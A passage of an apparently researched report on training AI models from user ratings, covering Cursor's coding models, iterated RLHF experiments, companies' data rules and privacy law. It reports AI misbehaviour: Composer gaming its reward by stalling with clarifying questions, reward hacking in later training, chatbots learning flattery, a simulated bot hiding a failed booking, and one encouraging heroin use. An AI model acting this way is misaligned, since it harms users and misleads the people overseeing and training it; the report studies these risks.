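Tab therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

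The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but programmers had fewer suggestions to reject, which is a benefit they can judge for themselves. If they had previously accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

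Users can't accept a suggestion that Tab doesn't show, so if Tab wrongly learned not to make suggestions in some kind of code, the reward would provide little evidence of the mistake. The method includes some randomness, so Tab would still occasionally make a suggestion there, but learning from those rare cases would be slow.

Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, developed a similar problem, in addition to the trick with broken commands described earlier. Jackson and colleagues found that it had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's reward encouraged too many clarifying questions, whereas Meta's biased thumbs-ups would have discouraged them. The share of responses in which Composer edited code would have kept falling sharply if staff hadn't noticed the decline and changed the reward.

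Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done and will complain, so each hack acts as a "bug report" on the training system. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the real-time training led users to keep 2.28% more of the model's edits in their code and send 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

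The argument is fairly convincing for code, because programmers usually find out when the code doesn't work. Even so, the reward had favoured Composer's excessive questions, and staff caught the problem by monitoring how often it edited code. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that flatters people or hides a failed booking, because the users it has fooled will not complain.

Avoiding user feedback wouldn't solve the problem either. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, a later model, on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program, and automatic tests checked whether it had succeeded. Cursor reports that training at this scale also led to unexpected reward hacking.

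### Does retraining correct errors or compound them?

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this directly with small models. A large reward model stood in for the human raters. In each of four rounds, it compared pairs of the chatbot's latest answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers used these judgements to train a smaller reward model, then trained the chatbot against it. They could tell that the chatbot was exploiting the smaller model's mistakes when its score from that model rose but the large model did not rate its answers any higher.

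Exploitation generally decreased with each round. When the chatbot exploited a weakness, the next set of comparisons included answers that exposed it, and the new reward model learned to score them lower. Keeping the data from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the latest. But the improvements shrank after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth, whichever method the researchers used.

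Training was reliable when each round started from the original model, but chatbots that continued from an earlier round's model often failed to recover from early mistakes. The café example shows one way errors can build up. One round of training multiplied the odds of an agreeable answer by 7.75, raising its share from 20% to 66%. If the developer starts each later round from the latest model and measures the KL penalty from there, the odds multiply by 7.75 each time. The share rises to 94% after the second round and 99% after the third, even though users' preferences haven't changed. If the developer always measures the penalty from the original model, the share stays at 66%.

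Meta's process starts from the same Llama model and brings in new data, which should limit this kind of drift. It can't prevent the drift entirely, because the new data includes answers selected from recent models' output.

The experiment by Wolf and colleagues also favoured retraining because the large reward model's standard didn't shift as the chatbot changed, and its feedback never stopped. Each round could therefore correct the last. Real users' standards may shift along with the product, as Bob's did, and dissatisfied users may leave. Retraining is then likely to correct mistakes that users notice and still object to, such as broken code, but reinforce those they have come to like or can't detect. To catch the second kind, a developer needs judgements that the product hasn't influenced, such as those of paid raters with fixed instructions or people who have never used it.

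Retraining more often makes it easier to keep the reward up to date, but it leaves less time to check each version. Cursor runs automatic tests before releasing each new Composer, which can catch a sudden drop in coding ability but not an effect that takes weeks to develop. At one update every five hours, Cursor could release more than 30 versions of Composer during a single seven-day test like Meta's. If a problem took a month to appear, Cursor could release about 140 versions before it showed up in the first one.

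## What happens to a conversation when its user rates it?

To train on a rating, a developer has to keep the rated conversation, which may be about someone who has never used the chatbot. Suppose Tom, who plans shifts in an office, pastes in an email from his colleague Nadia saying she is about to start chemotherapy. He asks for a new rota, a kind reply to Nadia, and a spreadsheet formula to count everyone's shifts. The formula doesn't work, so he clicks the thumbs-down under it. Tom is only complaining about the formula, but if he has a personal account with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, his click also lets the company keep Nadia's email and train on it.

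### The rules at four companies

The table compares the rules for ratings at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It draws on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's help pages and privacy policy, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and Meta's privacy policy. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the wording of the Anthropic and Meta policies.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Meta AI |
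|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the rules | August and November 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 | July 2026 |
| What the company gets with a rating | The whole conversation | The whole conversation, but not raw data from connected apps | The conversation, plus any files and data from connected apps | No separate rule for ratings |
| Training on it after the user opts out | Yes | Yes | Yes | In 2024, most users could not opt out |
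| How long the company keeps it | No period on the help pages | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years | As long as Meta needs it |
| Whether people may read it | Not stated on the help pages | Not stated on the help pages | Yes | Yes, in some cases |
| Separated from the account | Not promised on the help pages | Yes, before use | Yes, once reviewed | Only "in some cases" |
| Business accounts | No training by default | Same as personal accounts, unless the owner turns ratings off | Ratings don't train the models behind Google's office tools | Chats with businesses may be used to improve Meta's AI |

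The rule on ratings matters most to people who have opted out of training. Anthropic's help pages say that the company "may" train on rated conversations, but its privacy policy says that it "will use" reported material to improve its models even after an opt-out. If Tom had turned training off because he often deals with colleagues' private affairs, his thumbs-down would undo that choice for this conversation.

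A rating can also extend how long a company keeps a conversation. When a user deletes an ordinary conversation with Claude, Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. It keeps rated conversations for five years. The difference is smaller for users who allow training, because Anthropic may keep their other conversations for up to five years too. When someone turns off Google's Keep activity setting, Google stores their chats for 72 hours, but if they rate an answer, it can keep that conversation for up to three years.

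Storing conversations for a long time can be useful for research. Sharma and colleagues studied a year of rated conversations with Claude and found that conversations at risk of distorting users' beliefs, judgements or actions had become more common, particularly after May 2025. They could not tell whether Claude had changed or different people had started rating it.

With Keep activity off, a rating may send Google more than one conversation. Google says the context it collects includes "the last 24 hours of your chats". If Tom had asked Gemini about his own health in the morning, complaining about a formula that afternoon might send the health conversation too. Google's page about sending feedback, however, mentions only the associated conversation.

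Google and Anthropic also treat connected apps differently. If Gemini had found Nadia's email in Tom's mailbox, Google could collect the email with his rating. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services unless the user copies it into the chat. But it stores the rest of the conversation, including any mention of the chemotherapy in Claude's reply.

### Whose name comes off?

Tom gets some protection because Anthropic removes his user ID and doesn't combine the rated conversation with his others. But neither step removes Nadia's name from the email he pasted in. Even if a filter deleted her name, someone who knew the office might recognise her from the dates of her absence and the names on the rota.

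Separating a conversation from an account can also make the conversation harder to delete. Google says that when users delete their activity, it keeps chats that reviewers have already seen, because those chats are no longer connected to the account. If a reviewer had already seen Tom's conversation, he couldn't withdraw it, even if he realised his mistake within an hour.

Nadia has even less control. Anthropic has a privacy policy for people who don't use its products, but she can't ask the company to delete her email if she doesn't know it has a copy. Under Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy, Tom was responsible for making sure he had the right to share the email. That may help settle who is to blame, but it does little to protect Nadia, since few people ask a colleague's permission before getting help with a reply.

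### An employee can share what the employer withheld

Tom would more likely do this on a work account, where the companies' rules differ most. By default, Anthropic does not train on conversations from its business products. But if an employee clicks either thumb, the same rule applies as on a personal account. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can prevent this by turning off the "Rate chats" setting. If the owner doesn't know about the setting, any employee can release a conversation that their employer thought was excluded from training.

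Google has stricter limits for its business customers. In its October 2026 rules for Workspace, its set of office tools, Google says it doesn't use feedback to train the models behind Workspace's AI features, but may keep it for up to 18 months. In apps such as Gmail and Docs, Google receives the prompt, the answer and the source documents unless the user clears the checkboxes for sharing them. Tom could therefore report a bad formula without sending Nadia's email, but he would have to notice the boxes and clear them.

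OpenAI does not train on content from its business products by default either. Companies that use its developer platform can choose to allow feedback. When an employee at one of these companies clicks thumbs-down on the platform's test page, OpenAI offers the option to share the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

### What the user sees when clicking

ChatGPT's feedback form includes a notice that OpenAI may use the current chat to improve and train its models. Rating a response in Gemini takes less effort. According to Google's help page *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, users click Good response or Bad response, and they need to click Submit only if they add a reason or comment. Google discloses on the same page that it adds the associated conversation to the feedback, but few people read a help page before rating a response.

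Some users are unsure what the buttons do. In *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone who had turned training off asked whether others who had done the same could still see the thumbs. They could, and one of them tried to work out ChatGPT's rule from OpenAI's instructions for developers. OpenAI now states the rule clearly on its help pages, but people who have opted out still see the buttons and could reasonably assume that their opt-out covers everything they do in the app.

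Tom would probably expect the company to receive the formula and his request for it, because nobody could fix the problem without them. He would have less reason to expect it to receive an email from several messages earlier, keep it for years and train a model on it. A notice that the company may use "the current chat" covers the email but doesn't remind him that it's there. His consent is therefore weak even if the notice is accurate, and Nadia has given none. European law has its own tests for whether consent is valid and whether a company may use personal data without it.

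Companies' terms give them plenty of freedom in how they use feedback. ConductAtlas' *Feedback License Grant* quotes Anthropic's consumer terms, which let the company use feedback "however we choose" and without payment. ConductAtlas' *Feedback storage of full conversation* counts similar clauses at 286 of 343 platforms. That count probably overstates how many companies store whole conversations after a rating, because the one example given from another company is a general clause about collecting data from people who browse without logging in.

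### Feedback without a click

Users give implicit feedback without filling in a feedback form, so they won't see any warning placed there. One example is continuing a conversation, which Meta's user-signal models learn to predict. Meta's July 2026 privacy policy, as recorded by ConductAtlas, covers the content of people's exchanges with its AI features and the time, frequency and duration of their activity. A user's next message to Meta AI could therefore count in favour of the previous answer, with no sign of this on the screen.

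It is less clear what happens to implicit feedback from people who have opted out. The blogger behind Key Discussions had opted out of training at Anthropic and objected when Claude Code, the company's coding tool, asked for a rating anyway. The blogger also asked whether starting the next message with "Good job" would count as feedback and let OpenAI train on the conversation.

At Anthropic, complimenting an answer in the middle of a chat does not seem to override a user's opt-out from training. The exception to the opt-out covers material that users have "explicitly reported", for example through the feedback buttons, and a compliment is not a report. The opt-out covers Claude's answers as well as what users write, so Anthropic could not train on the praised answer. But the opt-out doesn't mention usage information, which Anthropic collects separately and which includes how people use the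 service. A company could count how often opted-out users ask for a new answer and use the totals to choose between two versions of a model, without training on anyone's words.

### How the defaults changed

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer conversations only if users had opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the new policy as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic presented it as a choice, writing that it would use people's chats if they allowed it. Wheeler's description fits the policy, which lets Anthropic train on conversations "unless you opt out through your account settings".

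The change took effect on 8 October 2025, ten days later than first planned, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Anthropic also extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who allow training. For rated conversations, the storage period fell from the 10 years given in an older Anthropic help page, *How long do you store personal data*, to five years.

Meta's changes affected advertising as well as training. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reports that Meta's December 2025 policy covers prompts, answers and feedback given to its AI, and lets Meta use people's interactions with it to personalise ads. The policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user, so if Nadia had a Facebook account, Tom's messages could add to what Meta recorded about her, even if she never opened the chatbot.

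Meta has given users less choice about training. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out, although users anywhere could delete their chats with Meta AI to keep them out of future training. Where people can't opt out, the company can already use their conversations for training, so a rating only adds a label.

Stanford researchers King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. The policies often left out important details, so the researchers could report what the companies allowed themselves to do, but not always what they did.

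### What can a trained model give away?

A model sometimes memorises part of its training data and repeats it to someone else. The risk of this happening with a rated conversation depends on how the developer uses the conversation. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) found that models were much less likely to memorise data used to train a reward model, or used in the reinforcement learning that followed, than data they were fine-tuned on directly. Learning directly from preferences, without a reward model, led to more memorisation than reinforcement learning did.

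This makes sense because only fine-tuning teaches the chatbot to reproduce its examples. Most of what the models memorised during fine-tuning also stayed memorised after reinforcement learning. Meta uses predicted reactions to choose fine-tuning examples. This may be safer against reward hacking, but by this measure it carries more risk of memorisation, so Nie and colleagues' filtering of conversations for privacy matters more.

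KTO treats Nadia's email only as context, so Tom's thumbs-down on the formula would not teach the chatbot to repeat the email. A thumbs-up on the reply to Nadia would be riskier if the reply mentioned her treatment.

Even then, one rating is unlikely to make the chatbot recite the reply. Suppose the reply has 200 words or word fragments, and the starting model gives each an average probability of 50%. The model then has about a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of writing exactly that reply. If training raises r to 10, as in the earlier example, where r is KTO's measure of how much more probable an answer has become, the chance is still about 1 in 10⁵⁶. The risk grows if the developer trains on the same text many times. A short detail, such as a name and a diagnosis, is also easier to memorise than a whole message.

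Finding out that a conversation was in the training data can be much easier than getting the model to repeat it. In a membership inference test, someone who already has the text checks whether the model treats it differently from similar text that was not used in training. For a liked answer, the tester can calculate r by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer before and after training. If r is 10 for Tom's reply and close to zero for similar replies, the developer probably trained on Tom's reply.

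Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) developed tests of this kind for preference data in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*. The tests worked better on models trained with DPO than on models trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. This fits the findings on memorisation, since DPO also directly changes the probabilities of the rated answers.

These tests can be misleading when few of the conversations being checked were used for training. Suppose a test flags 60% of the conversations a developer trained on and 10% of those it did not. If the developer used one in 100, only about 6% of the flagged conversations would have been in the training data. An outsider would also struggle to run the test on a commercial chatbot, because it requires the probabilities from two versions of the model.

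A stranger couldn't learn about Nadia's illness this way, because running the test requires already having the text that mentions it. The tests may be more useful for checking on companies. If a user kept copies of conversations that a company had promised not to train on, an auditor with access to the models could look for signs that the company had trained on them.

Deleting a conversation doesn't undo training on it. Anthropic says that a deleted chat stays in training runs that have already started and in models it has trained. The companies try to limit this problem before training. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, and Anthropic says in *Updates to our consumer terms* that it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Meta also describes extensive cleaning, but acknowledges that its training data may include names and other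 details from people's interactions with its AI.

### Who else can read the stored copy?

Nadia's email is more likely to reach another person through the stored conversation than through the trained model. At Google, specially trained teams review feedback and the conversations attached to it. Google advises people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but Tom had already pasted in the email when he decided to rate the formula.

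Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* reports that contractors said they had read chats in which people flirted with Meta's chatbot or discussed problems in their lives, sometimes giving their locations and job titles. Two contractors who had also worked for other technology companies said Meta's tasks were more likely to include personal information. Meta responded that it had strict measures for employees and contractors who see such data. These accounts concern conversations in general, but a thumbs-down might make review more likely, since someone has to find out what went wrong.

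Stored conversations can also leak by accident. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. The bug was unrelated to training and could also have exposed unrated conversations. But the longer a company keeps a conversation, the more likely it is that an error or attack will expose it.

Courts can also override a company's usual limits on storage. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had to preserve new conversations until late September. In November, the court ordered it to give lawyers for the news organisations suing it 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Most of the people in those conversations had nothing to do with the dispute.

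Anthropic's July 2026 policy allows it to share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to comply with the law or a legal process. If Tom had deleted the conversation without rating it, Anthropic would normally have had no copy to hand over after 30 days. Because he clicked thumbs-down on a formula, a court could still order the company to produce Nadia's email almost five years later.

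## What does the law require before feedback is used for training?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a company needs a legal ground for everything it does with personal data, including training on a rated conversation. Of the six grounds in the law, the two usually used for feedback are the user's consent and the company's "legitimate interests". Legitimate interests allow the company to act without asking if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people in the data.

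Suppose Tom and Nadia both live in Ireland. Tom clicked thumbs-down on a broken formula in a conversation that also contained Nadia's email about chemotherapy.

### Is a thumbs-down consent?

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Tom clicked the button on purpose, but he did it to report a wrong formula, so his click doesn't clearly show that he agreed to training on everything above it. The company would have a stronger case for consent if a notice beside the button explained this use.

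Tom's choice is also not very free if he can't report the fault without handing over the conversation. A separate, unticked box for training would easily solve that. It is harder to let him withdraw consent once the company has separated the conversation from his account.

Consent hardly works for implicit feedback, because people who reword a question aren't agreeing to anything. Unless the company asked for permission earlier, it will normally have to rely on legitimate interests.

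### The three-step test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained how legitimate interests apply to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion gives regulators a framework for judging each case separately and does not list approved practices. A company relying on legitimate interests must pass all three steps of the legitimate interests test.

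The first step is to identify a legitimate interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify, but "improving our products" is riskier. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment in which the EU's highest court accepted that product improvement might be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could justify Meta's tracking of people across other websites and apps, because the data collection was so extensive and users could not reasonably expect it. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer does expect the company to look at that answer, so the court's doubt applies only in part to feedback.

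The second step is necessity. The company has to show that using the data would serve its purpose and that no less intrusive method would work as well. To fix Tom's formula, it needs his request and the faulty answer, but probably not an email from several messages earlier. In many conversations, earlier messages help explain why an answer failed, which is a reason to keep the relevant context but doesn't justify keeping Nadia's name. The EDPB suggests replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones, and notes that this suits the training of language models, where those details often don't matter.

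The third step weighs the company's interest against the interests of the people the data is about. Regulators look at how private the data is, how its use could affect those people, and what they could reasonably expect. Regulators may also ask whether the company uses the data only to tailor the service to one user or to change it for all customers, as training on ratings usually does. Describing the training in a privacy policy isn't enough to show that people could reasonably expect it.

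A company that fails the third step can add safeguards and try again. The EDPB's examples include waiting between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start. An opt-out doesn't meet that description if it stops applying when the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down.

People also have a right to object, for reasons specific to their situation, to processing based on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override theirs. Tom had turned training off because he deals with colleagues' private affairs, which is a reason of this kind, though a company might argue that changing a setting is not a formal objection. If it does count as one, the company would need either valid consent from the later click or a compelling reason to override his objection, and a wrong formula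 is a weak reason to train on Nadia's email.

### Health data and people who never agreed

The GDPR has stricter rules for data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and a few other subjects. It forbids companies from using such data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. The two that seem most relevant to a chatbot are that the person has explicitly consented or has clearly made the information public. Tom could consent to the use of his own health data, but not Nadia's, and she had not made hers public because she had told only her colleagues.

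The opinion doesn't analyse these rules in detail, but it quotes the 2023 judgment on mixed data. Under that judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. The effect depends on what counts as a set. If it is one conversation, the company may not train on any of Tom's, including the formula. On the widest reading, it is the whole training file. Suppose a company collects a million rated conversations, 1% of them mention someone's illness, and a filter catches 95% of those. The remaining 500 or so would make the whole file unlawful to use.

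In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne took a more lenient view in May 2025, in urgent proceedings about Meta's plan to train on public posts. It held that the ban on using a third person's sensitive data takes effect only when that person asks for its removal. This would make training practical, since no filter catches all sensitive data. But it would do little for Nadia, who doesn't know there is anything to remove. Her email was also private, unlike the posts in the Meta case.

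Nadia's position is weak under the ordinary rules too. The EDPB distinguishes between data that a company collects directly from a person and data that it gets from someone else. Nadia's email is in the second category. She has no account through which the company could inform her, and she had no reason to expect it to hold her email. That should count heavily in her favour in the third step. The GDPR also normally requires a company to inform people when it gets their data from someone else. A company is exempt if this would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB says that companies may use this exception only when they fully meet its conditions.

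### What can erasure mean after training?

Once a company has trained on a conversation, what the law can require depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB says a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or of getting that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. The developer has to provide evidence of this. That would be easier if it had used Tom's conversation only to train a reward model, because models memorise less of the data used in this way.

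If a company trained on data unlawfully, regulators can fine it, suspend the processing, or order it to delete part of the dataset. If deleting only part isn't possible, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. They can also consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

A developer that trains a new version every few weeks can provide a partial remedy with almost no extra work by leaving a conversation out of the next round. But if the next version starts from the last one instead of from an older model, whatever the last one learned from the conversation will remain.

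If a company unlawfully collects users' ratings, a model trained on them may learn to praise users but retain no information about any of them. According to the EDPB, the GDPR would not apply to running a model that is truly anonymous, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. Regulators could still act against the training itself. But the GDPR's erasure rules protect the people in the data, and they don't cover the model's tendency to praise users because it isn't anyone's personal data.

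### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus is a package of proposals from the European Commission to simplify the EU's digital laws. One part amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and postponed some of its deadlines. That part has been in force since July 2026. The part that would change the GDPR's rules on training data is not yet law, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains.

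The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which Parliament and the Council must agree on a text. On 17 November, an article listed on netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned.

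Under the Council's text, the GDPR would state that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests. KIberblick points out that many companies already rely on this ground, so the change would mainly settle a legal dispute. People would keep the right to object. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Commission had also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, but the Council wants to keep the current one and add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing identifying details with codes).

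Of the proposed changes, an exception to the ban on using sensitive data would matter most to Nadia. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* counts it among the three most important provisions for AI. If it became law, a company might no longer break the ban just because its filter missed her email.

In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls the Council's position "digital expropriation" and says it creates massive loopholes. This criticism seems too strong for the clause on legitimate interests if companies still have to pass the three-step test. It is fairer for the exception for sensitive data, which would weaken a rule that now protects people who never used the chatbot.

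### What regulators have decided

The best-known European case ended without settling what the law requires before feedback is used for training. In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. Among other things, it found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal ground for training before it started using people's data. Feedback was part of the background to the case, since OpenAI said in its appeal that it had released ChatGPT in 2022 as a research preview to gather feedback from a wide range of users.

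The court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because it found that the Irish regulator, rather than the Garante, had authority over the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). When a company has its only European base in one member state, that country's regulator normally leads cases that affect several countries. The Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court held that authority belongs to whichever regulator is in charge when the final decision is made, and by November that was the Irish regulator.

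The court therefore didn't consider OpenAI's other objections. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The judgment gives other companies no reason to think the training was lawful. The Garante could still appeal when the ruling came out, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

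In 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for failings that included the lack of a proper legal ground, as the EDPB's *AI* reports. But it left the legal grounds for training to a separate inquiry. It asked Luka how it had protected data while developing the model, what kinds of data it had used, and whether it had made the data anonymous, according to Garante (2025). According to the same notice, the Garante would not apply the additional penalty of publishing the order, pending an appeal, so the fine may not be final. The argument that worked for OpenAI would help Luka only if Luka also had a European base when the Garante decided.

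Regulators have achieved more by intervening early. The Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and within weeks OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training. In 2024 the Irish regulator got Meta to delay training on public posts by almost a year. It also went to court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. The Cross-Border Data Forum argues that such interventions change how companies behave but don't establish what the law means. The Meta and X cases were about public posts, so they don't settle whether a company may train on a private conversation because the user clicked thumbs up or down.

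### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. A company may usually train on the data it collects unless doing so breaks a promise it made or a more specific rule applies.

About twenty states have general privacy laws. California's lets residents see and delete their data and stop companies from selling it or sharing it for targeted advertising. That opt-out doesn't cover a company that trains its own model on its own users' chats. But California requires a company's use of data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to a purpose people would expect, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. This resembles the European test, except that companies don't have to choose a legal ground first. California also amended its law to clarify that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. Since July 2026,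 Connecticut has required companies covered by its privacy law to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 its staff warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The warning is not binding, but it follows earlier cases. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had changed its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it had already collected.

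This protects people from unannounced changes more than from training itself. A company that announces a new default, asks existing users to choose and applies the change only to later conversations has probably avoided the problem, even if many people click through without reading. If the terms have always exempted ratings from the opt-out, nothing has quietly changed, so the FTC would have to argue that the opt-out switch itself misled people, for instance because it appeared to cover everything.

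When the FTC does find a violation, the remedy can be severe. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the models it had developed with users' photos, because the company had misled users about facial recognition and the deletion of their photos. The EDPB later described the same remedy as possible in Europe.

Children under 13 have stronger protection. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a service to get a parent's permission before collecting a child's data if the service is aimed at children or knows the data is from a child. The FTC's amended rule, which companies had to follow from April 2026, forbids keeping the data indefinitely. The FTC has also said that a company needs separate permission from the parent to give a child's data to another company to train AI. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had kept children's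 voice recordings from its Alexa assistant for too long and used them to improve its software.

The law's weakness is that a company can say its general chatbot isn't aimed at children and that it doesn't know which users are under 13. A child's thumbs-up would then enter the training data like any other. The law doesn't cover teenagers aged 13 to 17.

### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law has no general ground like legitimate interests, so a company that wants to train on conversations will usually need consent. Sensitive information, which includes health data and anything about a child under 14, requires separate consent: the person must agree to that particular use, not just to the general terms. China's 2023 rules for generative AI also require consent or another lawful ground for using personal information in training data.

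China has since added rules for human-like chatbots. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. A companion app clearly fits this description, a coding assistant does not, and a general chatbot that some people treat as a friend is a borderline case.

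A draft published for comment in December 2025 would have barred providers from training on users' interaction data or sensitive information without separate consent, unless another law allowed it. Under such a clause, a thumbs-down that also released the conversation would not count as consent, because the user would have to agree to the training itself. Training on implicit feedback would require the same consent. However, only the April text is binding, and it may differ from the draft on this point.

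The final rules also require providers to assess safety and report to the authorities before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that the rules limit how the models behave and hold providers liable for violations.

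### Does any law reach the flattery itself?

A company could meet every consent requirement and still train a chatbot to flatter people. In Europe, two bans in Article 5 of the AI Act come closest to forbidding this. They have applied since February 2025.

The first applies to AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

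The second applies to systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must again have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Suppose a chatbot has learned from thumbs-ups to praise weak business plans. It calls a user's plan for a café wonderful, and he borrows money, signs the lease and loses his savings. Nobody at the company intended this. The word "purposefully" seems to exclude such a case from the first ban, but the phrase "the aim or the effect" suggests the ban could still apply, and the Act's introductory text says the company need not have intended to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025, which aren't binding, also interpret the ban broadly. They recognise that a system can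 learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, and mention reinforcement learning from human feedback as one way this can happen.

The introductory text makes an allowance for distortion that comes from outside the system and that the company could not reasonably foresee. That would be a poor defence here, because the company chose to put ratings in the reward and researchers had described the link between human approval and sycophancy by 2023. Since OpenAI published its account of the April 2025 update, no large developer can plausibly call the risk unforeseeable.

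The other conditions are harder to meet. Ordinary praise may not count as manipulation, even if undeserved. It is also difficult to prove that the user would otherwise have turned down the lease, because people sign bad leases without a chatbot's encouragement too. Experiments can show that a chatbot's agreement changes decisions on average, as Cheng and colleagues found with people's willingness to apologise, but they don't establish that it changed a particular user's decision. A refusal to apologise would also rarely count as significant harm.

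The simulated chatbots described earlier show where the bans would and would not apply. The one that invented a restaurant booking was clearly deceptive, but a spoiled anniversary dinner is probably not significant harm. The one that encouraged a recovering addict to take heroin would easily meet the harm condition, and the second ban might apply if his addiction counted as a disability. Mateo's case is more difficult. He believed that the chatbot's advice was infallible, and the chatbot had learned to exploit such trust, but being too trusting is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. A regulator would have to use the first ban and show that the chatbot's encouragement was a manipulative technique.

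American consumer protection law, the basis of the states' suits against OpenAI, may be more flexible. The FTC can call a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, and users can hardly avoid flattery they don't recognise. In 2025 California's legislature took a more direct approach, passing a bill to keep children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating their beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety, but the governor vetoed it.

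A regulator could also use the GDPR to argue that a company has no legitimate interest in training on ratings if it knows that the training makes its chatbot manipulate people. An interest must be lawful to count as legitimate, and the EDPB names the AI Act's bans among the rules that regulators should consider when deciding whether an interest is lawful. It also lists manipulative AI among the misuses that a company's safeguards should limit. To support the argument, the regulator could ask for the company's own comparison of models trained with and without users' ratings, and would not need to find a user whose decision had changed.

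## Can a developer learn from feedback without collecting conversations?

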